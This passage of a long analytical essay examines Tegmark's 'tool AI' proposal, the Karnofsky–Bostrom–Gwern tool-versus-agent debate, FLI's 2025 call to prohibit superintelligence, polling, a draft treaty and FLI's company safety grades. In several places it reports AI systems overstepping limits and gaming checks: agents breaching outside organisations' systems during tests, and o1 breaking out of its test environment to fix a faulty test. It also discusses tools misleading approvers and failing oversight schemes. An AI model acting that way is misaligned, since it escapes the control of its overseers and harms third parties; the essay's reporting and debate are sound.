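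The chatbot is harder to classify. Aguirre rated GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor expert, and rated OpenAI's later model o3 as expert, so a leading chatbot of 2026 is at least general and expert. His definition of autonomy also covers systems that someone could easily make autonomous, and companies now use the same models to run chatbots and agents. If a little extra software can turn the chatbot into an agent, both belong in the top tier.

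Under Tegmark's definition, a chatbot looks like a tool because its user can ignore the answer or close the window. But he told a commenter that the standards would prohibit the release of any AI without a quantitative guarantee that it was controllable. No company has such a guarantee for a chatbot, so a strict regulator would have to take all chatbots off the market, which would not be "full steam ahead". A lenient regulator would put chatbots in a low tier and require less. Tegmark leaves that choice to the regulator.

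Another commenter asked in 2024 where OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, would fit. The commenter wrote that the West would have to abandon that whole line of development because nobody could give a confident numerical guarantee for o1, and that calling it a tool seemed a stretch. Tegmark replied to the commenter's remark about referendums but did not address o1.

The choice of test matters most for coding agents. Given a task such as repairing a large program, a coding agent writes, runs and corrects code with little supervision. Its maker could call it a tool, since a customer sets its goal and can stop it. It also falls short of AGI in Legg's sense if it is poor at other cognitive tasks. Aguirre would require approval before anyone trained it, and would prohibit it if its model had passed the computing limit. AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems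 during tests in 2026, which makes it difficult to argue that a customer's ability to stop an agent is enough.

### The dispute that began in 2012

The term "tool AI" is older than Tegmark's essay and originally meant something narrower. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used it in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The idea grew out of his 2011 discussion with Jaan Tallinn, who later co-founded FLI. Karnofsky accused the institute of neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent, in a passage that *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints.

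Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it compares routes and shows the best one, which the driver can reject. Google Maps has no goal that would give it a reason to deceive the driver.

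*Tools versus agents* illustrates the distinction with a request to prevent human suffering. The program might find two plans, killing everybody and curing every disease. An agent that scored the first plan higher would carry it out, but a person reading a tool's report would see the problem. Karnofsky thought that even an AGI could work as a tool, and that such a tool might help researchers so much with safety that it made earlier work on the subject unnecessary.

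By this definition a self-driving car is not a tool, because it acts. Tegmark counts it as one because people control it.

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher, answered Karnofsky in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarises his points. Bostrom worries about the first of Karnofsky's steps, because a program that searches well enough for plans will eventually find "creative" and dangerous ones. A system that only answers questions might also steer its users towards easy questions, or try to make the world simpler so that its predictions come true. Even a perfectly confined system can help a person who wants to do harm.

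Human approval is a weaker check than it seems. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary of a plan might leave out the worst side effect or make the plan look as attractive as possible. People also check less as they come to trust a system, as drivers do with satellite navigation. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the AI itself may be its owner's most effective resource, so the best plan for reaching almost any goal could be to put the AI in charge of it. The program could recommend this without wanting power, and its recommendation might be correct.

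Gwern himself argues that agents will beat tools anyway, first because they are faster. If a person's approval takes up half the time of a decision, making the rest instantaneous only doubles the speed. High-frequency traders can't accept that delay. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the human at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided the games.

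The second argument, about intelligence, is that a system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which outside software to use will learn more efficiently than one that can't. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose just to answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent can learn when to hold back, and it is about performance, not safety, so a regulator could accept all of this and still prefer the tool.

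Language models gained most of their breadth by predicting a fixed body of text, with no power to act, which supports Karnofsky on one point more than Gwern might have expected. But Gwern notes how well GPT-3, an earlier model trained this way, could imitate an agent. Karnofsky had stressed that programmers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out, and leave out the second step. They can put it back just as easily by letting the model's output run as commands. A company can therefore sell a tool in his sense that its customers can turn into an agent the same day.

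### The objections to Tegmark

The first exchange about tool AI under Tegmark's essay began with a commenter he addressed as Gordon, who liked the argument against the entente strategy but not the proposal that followed it. Gordon asked what Tegmark thought of the long-standing arguments that tool AI only looks safer. Tegmark answered that he had defined tool AI as controllable, so any system without a guarantee of control would fail the standards. Governments already restrict who may use dangerous things that people can control, such as plastic explosives.

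Gordon replied that this use of the term was confusing. Most people hear "tool" and think of a hammer, which does nothing on its own. But Tegmark's definition doesn't rule out agency, so an AI agent could qualify if somebody controlled it in some unspecified sense. In that case, Gordon wrote, tool AI was only a new name for what the field already called safe, aligned or controllable AI, and the plan was simply to build AI safely, with too little detail to act on.

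Gordon is right about the definition. Tegmark wrote to Noosphere89 of countries developing "increasingly powerful yet controllable tool AGI", so under his definition an AGI would become a tool as soon as someone learned to control it. This makes it harder to assess his main promise, that tool AI can do almost everything people currently want from AI. The claim is interesting and might be false if "tool" means something like AlphaFold. But if the term includes a controlled AGI, the claim is nearly empty, because it means only that a safe AGI would be very useful.

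The criticism applies more to the name "tool AI" than to the policy. Requiring a company to prove its product safe before selling it is a definite rule, and American law does not apply it to AI. Tegmark would leave the detail Gordon wanted to regulators, but they would need a test of controllability, which he doesn't supply. One defender in the comments suggested defining tool AI more strictly, as a program that answers a question from the data it has, without seeking more, and then shuts down. A regulator could easily check whether a product met that definition, but most of what AI companies now sell would not meet it.

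Another objection, from a commenter called Tamsin, was that a controllable tool can help someone build an uncontrollable one. Tamsin wrote that a harmless "superassistant" is one query away from producing code that ends the world. Tegmark agreed that reasonable standards would presumably ban fully unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones. He asked what standards Tamsin would propose and said many politicians would like to know.

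The difficulty with his answer is that the dangerous step may look like ordinary work. Designing an AI is largely programming, so an assistant that is good at programming will also be good at designing AI, and a rule against helping with AI research would require telling the two apart. Aguirre points out that AI systems already help to build their successors, and would forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously, but a person could still ask for each improvement in turn. His limit on computing power handles this case better than any rule about assistants, because it applies to the resulting system, whoever or whatever designed it.

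### What customers buy

Tegmark argued for tool AI at the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2024, and that month the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI* called on governments and the technology industry to build it. Companies have largely pursued autonomous AI instead. According to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the laboratories are trying to make AI act on its own because their users want it and it makes business sense. The page adds that AI may come to act on its own even if no one intends it to, since training an AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test.

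Gwern makes the same point about demand. People want to arrive without driving, not to get excellent advice about the route. Laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the switch to agents, but Gwern expects the pressure to remain. In one of Gwern's examples, the US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and there were signs that operational demands were slowly eroding human control. Tegmark counts today's military AI as a tool because commanders want to keep control of it, but this pressure makes control harder to keep.

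Governments restrict fentanyl even though people want it, and demand for other dangerous products is no argument against regulating them either. But demand does make it hard for companies to stick to tool AI voluntarily, for the same reason that Tegmark thought no company could pause alone. Tegmark's standards would solve this problem within a country by binding every company there. Aguirre's liability rules would work sooner because they need no new agency. A company deciding whether to sell a highly autonomous system would have to weigh the extra revenue against its liability for any harm the system did, and in the worst cases its executives could face criminal charges. But liability only deters harm if courts would survive to hear the case, and Aguirre accepts that large-scale risks also call for regulation.

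## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

FLI's public call of 22 October 2025 was much simpler than Tegmark's tool AI policy. It dealt only with superintelligence and included no risk tiers, failure rates or limits on computing power.

### Two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is also "strong public buy-in". Its introduction defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and states that many leading companies aim to build it within a decade.

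The first condition would require scientists to agree that people *will* build superintelligence safely, which depends on who builds it and how rushed they are, as well as on whether a safe method exists. Scientists would also have to agree that people could control it. Tegmark had previously treated alignment as an alternative to control, but the word "controllably" rules out alignment without control, along with the benevolent dictator and the protector god of *Life 3.0*.

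The second condition covers dangers that would remain even if the first were met. A superintelligence that did exactly what its owners told it to could still put most people out of work or give those owners enormous power, and the public could refuse it for either reason.

The six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have applied to systems more powerful than GPT-4. That threshold was hard to measure, but it was clear which companies would have to stop. The 2025 call has no end date and applies to systems defined by their abilities. No company had such a system, so none would have had to stop immediately unless a government decided that an ordinary training run might produce one.

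Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considers this the main improvement. In *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, he interprets the call as forbidding any step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He refused to sign the 2023 letter but was glad that it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad, because opponents have used the letter ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI.

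A commenter on his post wanted the prohibition to cover AGI too, arguing that anyone with a true AGI could turn it into a superintelligence by adding hardware or running copies in parallel. Another commenter replied that there wasn't yet enough agreement for that. That may be why FLI chose the higher threshold, but it doesn't address the first commenter's argument, which is close to Tegmark's own account of an intelligence explosion. If Tegmark is right about how quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence, a government that waited for clear signs of superintelligence would act too late.

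### The signatories

FLI gathered a much more varied group of signatories than in 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's launch announcement, names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the AI researchers. The political signatories range from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI.

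FLI claimed five Nobel laureates among the signatories at the launch. One was Beatrice Fihn, who led the organisation that won the 2017 Peace Prize for its campaign against nuclear weapons. By the end of the month, the number of laureates had risen to eight, according to FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed, as had Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

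The number of signatures is less certain than the names. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 prominent signatories on 22 October. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported a total of over 15,000 signatures that day and almost 65,000 by the end of October. In mid-2026 the Statement's own page gave 71,390, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō, while FLI's list of its open letters gave 134,015. plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that signatures collected through Ekō get lighter checks before FLI adds them to the total. If the lower figure is right, about 90% of the signatures were collected by the end of October.

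The signatories did not all interpret the proposal the same way. Russell told FLI that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures, while FLI's newsletter put "Ban" in its headline. Tegmark, who spoke to many of the first signatories, found that their motives also differed. Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security, Bannon objected to a future in which American workers live on handouts, and religious leaders objected to engineers who joke about building a god. The coalition shows that the worry extends across parties and professions, but its members might not support the same law.

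### What the polls measured

FLI published a poll with the Statement. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster's report, the firm questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, by text message and through an online panel. It weighted the answers to match the population and gave a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents gave these opinions on how companies should develop advanced AI:

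| Opinion | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The first two answers on superhuman AI make up the 64% that FLI reported. FLI also said that only 5% supported the status quo, but that figure covers only people who wanted development "as quickly as possible". A better figure is 16%, which includes people who would leave the matter to normal business processes, as that also fairly describes the status quo. Tegmark exaggerated when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because he counted everyone outside the 5%, including people who were undecided or content to leave the matter to companies. Even using the 16% figure, opponents outnumbered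 supporters by four to one.

Before the pollster asked the question, respondents read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. They then rated reasons for and against, including curing diseases and human extinction. The briefing is fairly balanced, but it leaves people with extinction fresh in their minds, unlike most voters when they think about AI.

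Respondents also agreed with proposals that contradict one another. Regulating AI like medicines and regulating it like software were both among the three most popular approaches, although American law requires extensive testing of medicines before sale and hardly any testing of software. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52% supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both.

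A poll that forces people to choose avoids this problem. For its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which favours AI regulation, questioned 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 through online panels that people join voluntarily. When the choice was between a temporary ban on more powerful systems and no regulation, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%. When it was between the same ban and mandatory safety standards, they chose the standards by 66% to 21%. The ban was worded identically in both questions, so support for it fell from 63% to 21% only because the alternative changed.

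This result complicates any claim of a public mandate for prohibition. The 34% in FLI's poll who would allow superhuman AI once it is proven safe might be just as happy with strict standards, and the poll can't show how many would be. An older American survey listed by AI Impacts, a project that collects research on the future of AI, shows how much a plainly worded question can matter. It asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person, and 31% supported developing them while 27% were opposed. That survey predates ChatGPT, so the difference from FLI's poll may reflect a change in opinion as well as in wording.

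### Can a law define superintelligence?

Dean Ball was the best-known opponent of the call. He had helped write the White House's AI plan of July 2025 and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He and Tegmark argued over the Statement online, then met late in 2025 on the podcast Doom Debates, hosted by Liron Shapira. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* has the transcript.

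Ball's first objection is that a law banning superintelligence would have to define it. He imagines an AI that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, compressed a century of science into a decade, and become better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expects something like it by about 2030 and doesn't think it would be dangerous in itself. But it would be superintelligent by many definitions, so a ban might forbid it. He thinks that in practice legislators would allow GPT-6 and forbid GPT-7 because it sounded too frightening.

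FLI's own definitions partly support Ball. The launch announcement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the Statement specifies "essentially all". Ball's imagined system might meet the first definition but not the second.

Tegmark answered that the law wouldn't have to mention superintelligence. It would list harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make bioweapons or overthrowing the government, and companies would have to show independent experts that their product wouldn't cause these harms. His example was thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. A law against medicines that cause babies to be born without limbs wouldn't have covered a later drug that damaged the kidneys, so regulators ask for evidence about all side effects.

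He wrongly said that the drug had harmed over 100,000 American babies. It harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide but few in the United States, because the FDA had refused to approve it. The actual history is better evidence for requiring approval before sale than his version.

Ball noticed at once that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system. The FDA asks a panel whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and it requires neither of the Statement's two conditions, broad scientific consensus and public buy-in. Under such a law, a company with a good enough safety case could build superintelligence even if most scientists had doubts and most voters were opposed. Tegmark thinks nobody could make that case now, so the law and the Statement would have the same outcome until a company had a plausible one.

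Tegmark also defended the vagueness as deliberate. In an online exchange with Ball, which Mowshowitz reports, he pointed out that people called for a ban on child labour before anyone had settled the legal meaning of "child" or "labour". He argued that the demand created the political will, and experts then wrote the law. Ball replied that a ban on child labour is far easier to put into practice. He is right, because an inspector can find a child in a factory but has no agreed test for a superintelligent model. Tegmark mentioned a paper he wrote with Bengio and others that proposes a test for AGI, which put GPT-4 27% of the way there and GPT-5 57%. An overall score like this can track progress, but a model could score well below 100% and still be superhuman at hacking or at designing other AIs.

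Ball worried less about the ban than about the condition that it would end once superintelligence was safe. He told the blogger Scott Alexander that he would have stayed silent if the statement had demanded that superintelligence never be built. He argued that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a conditional ban would leave one officially approved group doing the work, perhaps a cartel of governments. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had assumed FLI added the conditions to win over people like Ball. Ball's worry is reasonable, because if governments ran the only lawful superintelligence project, the ban would have concentrated the power that many signatories feared.

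### Approval before release, or liability afterwards

Ball doubted that the FDA or the aviation regulator is a good model for regulating general-purpose software. An aircraft maker shows that each turbine blade has the right chemistry and that its suppliers follow certain procedures, not that its plane will never crash. Nobody knows what the equivalent would be for an AI that can do almost anything. He also argued that a regulator with power over a technology used in every industry would attract every industry that felt threatened. For example, established businesses and professions could use a rule against models that cause job losses to block products that would benefit nearly everyone.

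Tegmark replied with the risk tiers from his tool AI policy, under which a translation program would pass easily. He also offered a standard from nuclear power, where a company must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. That limit is a hundred times looser than the one in a million he gave in *The Hopium Wars*, and closer to the industry's record.

Ball asked what a company could say to prove that a general system is safe, and Tegmark said the company should have to work that out, so neither directly refuted the other. Tegmark's tool AI policy still has the problem that ordinary chatbots might also fail a demanding standard.

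Ball prefers that companies release products, courts make them pay for the harm they cause, and standards develop gradually from experience. He noted that OpenAI and Google already face lawsuits over physical harm linked to their chatbots. He also admitted the main weakness of this approach. If someone used a model to start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, a court could bankrupt OpenAI and the victims would still get almost nothing.

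For that reason Ball supports some rules before any harm occurs, where he can trace how a model would cause it. He had opposed SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill on AI disasters costing more than $500 million, because he doubted that training larger models would by itself make them dangerous. Then OpenAI's o1 showed that models could reason at length, and models became much better at biology and hacking. Ball raised his estimate of the risk and supported SB 53, a narrower law that makes companies disclose their safety protocols and report serious incidents. He also supports controls at physical bottlenecks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

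Tegmark returned to his comparison with research on dangerous viruses, which needs approval in advance. He called AI that automatically improves AI the digital version of such research. When he asked how soon Ball expected general safety standards, Ball said they would come gradually over the next decade or more. "After superintelligence, maybe?" Tegmark asked, and Ball agreed that they might.

Ball can accept that order because he doesn't assume that superintelligence is dangerous. But his method works only if courts and legislators can still respond after the first serious accident, and he gave no reason to expect that they could if the accident were a loss of control.

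### Banning alone

Ball called it a "really big cost" for the United States to slow itself down while others did not, but his argument didn't depend on it. He said he wasn't sure what losing the AI race to China would mean. He thought it would be bad if China set the technical standards, but his nightmare was an American society in which a small group controlled the technology, a protected middle class lived off its privileges, and everyone else had little power over their own lives. He thought a licensing system would make such a society more likely.

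Tegmark repeated his argument that China's rulers would never let a company build something that could overthrow them. He added a story from Elon Musk, who told Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would end up running the country. In the story, the officials looked dismayed, and China brought in its first AI regulations within about a month. The story is weak evidence, since China already had rules on recommendation algorithms and AI-generated media.

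Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want a worldwide halt, but they support Ball on this point. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even if China paused too, a halt that nobody enforced elsewhere might last only a couple of years before another country reached the same level.

### Ninety per cent and a hundredth of one per cent

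Shapira asked both men for their "P(doom)", the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Ball said it was below 1%, "0.01% or something like that", and later wrote that he had made the figure up on the spot because he doesn't take the concept seriously. Tegmark said it was over 90% if companies can keep launching whatever they like without anything like an FDA.

Ball and Tegmark were estimating different things. Shapira had asked Ball for the chance of extinction or a disaster on that scale within ten years if governments added no more regulation. Tegmark gave the chance, with no time limit, that people lose control of superintelligence. He also said he was "quite optimistic" overall because he expects governments to step in.

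He based his figure on the paper about the "Compton constant", which examined the most popular plan for controlling superintelligence, a chain in which weaker AIs supervise stronger ones. He said the plan failed 92% of the time in the most optimistic scenario. That is a good reason to distrust the plan, but it is a forecast for the world only if we also assume that nobody finds a better plan and that companies build superintelligence anyway.

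Ball gave several reasons for his low number. He thought that if a leading company's model seemed likely to overthrow the government, the company would call the government rather than release it. Tegmark agreed that no company would knowingly release such a model, but said that thalidomide's makers hadn't known their drug was dangerous either. Ball also pointed out that people have always used technology to improve technology, making better iron with iron tools and better computers with computers, without the process running out of control. Tegmark answered that every such loop has had humans in it, who act as a brake, whereas a nuclear chain reaction has no human in the loop and doubles in a fraction of a second.

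Tegmark has the stronger argument in this exchange, because every loop in the record included people and so provides little evidence about a loop without them. But the record does show that removing people from a process is usually slow and partial, which makes a sudden takeoff less likely.

Ball also argued that people who predict the effects of AI often assume that society won't adapt. Someone shown today's AI tools five years earlier would have predicted ruined elections and no more software engineers. This is a good argument against confident forecasts of mass unemployment, but it applies less well to a machine that outwits people, because such a machine would overcome their ability to adapt. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who has spent much of his career studying how societies adjust to technology, signed the Statement.

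Shapira concluded that these probabilities explained the whole disagreement, and that both men would favour similar policies if each put the risk at 25%. Ball's change of mind after o1 suggests that Shapira is partly right. But Ball also distrusts regulators. He said he wouldn't worry if the nine Supreme Court justices had to vote in public on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because they would approve it and move on. He feared a panel of interest groups with a vaguer task.

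Tegmark accepted that the process could become political. He said he would be very happy to start with "one very light requirement", a quantitative case that a new system won't overthrow the US government. Ball had just said that something close to this wouldn't worry him. He also said he would not have reacted so strongly to a call to work out what guarantees laboratories should give, and predicted that laboratories would voluntarily run a credible test for takeover risk if someone designed one. Both men agree that superintelligence is physically possible, that liability can't deal with the worst disasters, and that the White House plan was better for leaving superintelligence out. They disagree over whether the test has to exist before superintelligence is built, and whether a narrow rule would later be expanded.

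### Who would declare the conditions met?

FLI doesn't say who would decide that a scientific consensus exists. Climate science has a panel of governments and researchers that reviews the evidence, and a similar body could do the same for AI, but it would first have to choose its experts. Researchers employed by AI companies know the systems best but have a financial interest in the answer. Excluding them would satisfy Tegmark's demand for independence but leave out many of the people who have worked on controlling AI.

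There is also a theoretical question about what the experts could ever agree on. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that strict containment is impossible in principle. If a checker could tell, for any program, whether running it would harm people, then adding a harmful action to the end of a program would make the checker's verdict reveal whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine that, so no such checker can exist.

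This rules out a checker that works for every possible program, but someone could still prove that a particular program, designed to make the proof easy, is safe. Tegmark's research on provable safety needs only proofs about particular programs. However, if the experts insisted on a universal guarantee, the first condition could never be met and the prohibition would be permanent.

Public buy-in is easier to measure but even easier to manipulate. FLI doesn't say which public has to agree, or by what margin, and a superintelligence built in one country would affect every country. Kokotajlo recalled hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would be angry and not let it build one. A rich company could run a successful advertising campaign and then cite polls as evidence of consent.

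The University of Maryland uses a method that would be harder to influence. In its "public consultation" surveys, respondents read briefings and the strongest arguments on each side, which experts from both sides have checked. In the summer of 2025, 74% of the 1,202 adults it surveyed favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats. Support had been 81% in 2024, which shows that buy-in can fade. FLI doesn't say whether the prohibition would come back if people changed their minds after a government lifted it.

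### What a prohibition could look like

The most detailed design comes from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty, and Scher and colleagues presented it at the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's 2026 conference. They describe it as what the prohibition in FLI's Statement "could look like in practice".

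The United States and China would lead a coalition and enforce the rules on everyone else. The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach the banned level, but only a week to reach the level that requires approval.

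These limits are far lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models released in 2025, each took four or five times as much training as the treaty would allow. People could go on using existing models, and the treaty would make exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars, but nobody could train a new general model on that scale. Aguirre's proposed limit is a thousand times higher than the treaty's. Scher and colleagues explain that nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and that a limit set too high could be disastrous. But their treaty would surprise a legislator who thought FLI was asking to outlaw only a distant kind of machine, and it supports Ball's warning that a workable ban would also prohibit useful systems.

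This limit, like Aguirre's, would weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year, so they also want to ban research into more capable AI, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could monitor compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses this treaty as its framework and lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance.

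Until remote monitoring is good enough, inspectors would have to stay on site or owners would have to switch their chips off. The draft treaty allows less intrusive inspection methods at sensitive facilities so that governments will accept it. That may be necessary for an agreement, but governments would be most likely to cheat at sensitive military sites.

An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. These conditions would meet FLI's first condition in a fairly concrete way. Their list leaves out public buy-in, although they say leaders might also want unemployment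 and concentrated power dealt with first. The single project is close to the cartel that Ball feared.

### Objections from sceptics and lawyers

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz thought this was odd, because Krishnan doesn't expect AGI soon, let alone superintelligence. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence would affect nothing for years, so he should find it harmless. But to enforce the ban, governments would have to regulate the systems that come before superintelligence, and under the draft treaty those include models like the ones people already use. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off has good reason to object to that regulation.

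The legal paper *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that prohibition alone seldom stops a technology from spreading and may drive it underground or abroad. Aguirre accepts that developers can usually get around a local ban by moving, and he wants countries to agree on common rules that each enforces at home. To counter secret projects, Scher and colleagues rely on the difficulty of hiding thousands of specialised chips, but they concede that a much more efficient method would undermine their plan.

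They also answer the charge that such a treaty would help authoritarian governments. They admit that officials could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. But they argue that if the race continues, between one and ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology ever built. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research, and several countries could share the new powers and limit them to AI.

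The comparison works for readers who think superintelligence is likely to come soon. Ball doubts that it will resemble the machine its opponents describe, so in his view the treaty would immediately bring more surveillance and fewer new models in exchange for protection against a danger that may never arise.

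## The campaign's methods: company grades, alliances and public appearances

Governments will not adopt a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted unless politicians want it. FLI tries to build that support by publicly grading AI companies, while Tegmark presents his argument to audiences outside the technology industry, including the Vatican.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published safety grades for leading AI companies since November 2024. The fourth edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies. FLI supplies the evidence, and seven outside experts, all volunteers, award the grades. They judge each company against a fixed standard rather than against its rivals, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averages the grades and keeps individual reviewers' marks confidential.

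The 37 indicators fall into six areas. Risk assessment covers a company's tests for dangerous abilities, and safety frameworks are its published rules for what to do when a test finds one. Existential safety covers its plans for keeping control of very capable AI. The other three are current harms, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The evidence comes from research papers, company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey that FLI sends to the companies. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so their grades are based on public material.

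| Company | Score (out of 4.3) | Grade | Grade in December 2025 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F |

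All nine companies did badly on existential safety. Reviewers called even the constructive efforts "entirely inadequate". They also questioned two popular lines of research, which look for signs of trouble in a model's inner workings or its written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, got an F in that category although its chief executive had signed the 2025 Statement.

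The letter grades make some small differences look large. OpenAI dropped to a C with 2.28 points, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If one of the seven reviewers had graded it one step higher throughout, its average would have risen by about 0.04 and it would have kept its C+. The 0.69-point gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is much harder to attribute to one reviewer's grading.

FLI calls the panel independent, but several members hold strong views on AI safety. Stuart Russell signed both the 2023 letter and the 2025 Statement. David Krueger of the University of Montreal initiated the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. A panel that included someone like Dean Ball would probably have cared less about existential safety and given higher marks. The companies' ranking would have been less likely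 to change, since Anthropic came first in five of the six areas.

The grades measure what companies publish and promise, and how they organise their safety work. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that they don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use. A company that reports frankly on a dangerous model could therefore score higher than one that has a harmless model but publishes nothing about it.

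Events soon exposed this limit. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and OpenAI came first in risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with outside testers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of one of the company's own tests. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. The reviewers could not have known about those breaches. They had, however, advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model inside the company before using it widely there. This was good advice, and it shows that the written recommendations can be more useful than the letter grades.

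When the first edition of the Index appeared, Tegmark told *IEEE Spectrum* that "the purpose of this is not to shame anybody", according to a forum post titled *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The Future of Life Institute now says that the Index creates "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Shaming a company is hard to distinguish from putting reputational pressure on it, since a bad grade puts pressure on a company only if the company finds it embarrassing.

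The pressure seems to have led companies to disclose more. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five companies had answered the survey for the first time, and five did so again in 2026. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped their promises to pause on their own if a model came near certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A company risks little by answering a survey, but it could lose its lead by promising to pause, and grades alone are unlikely to outweigh that.

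### Who pays for FLI

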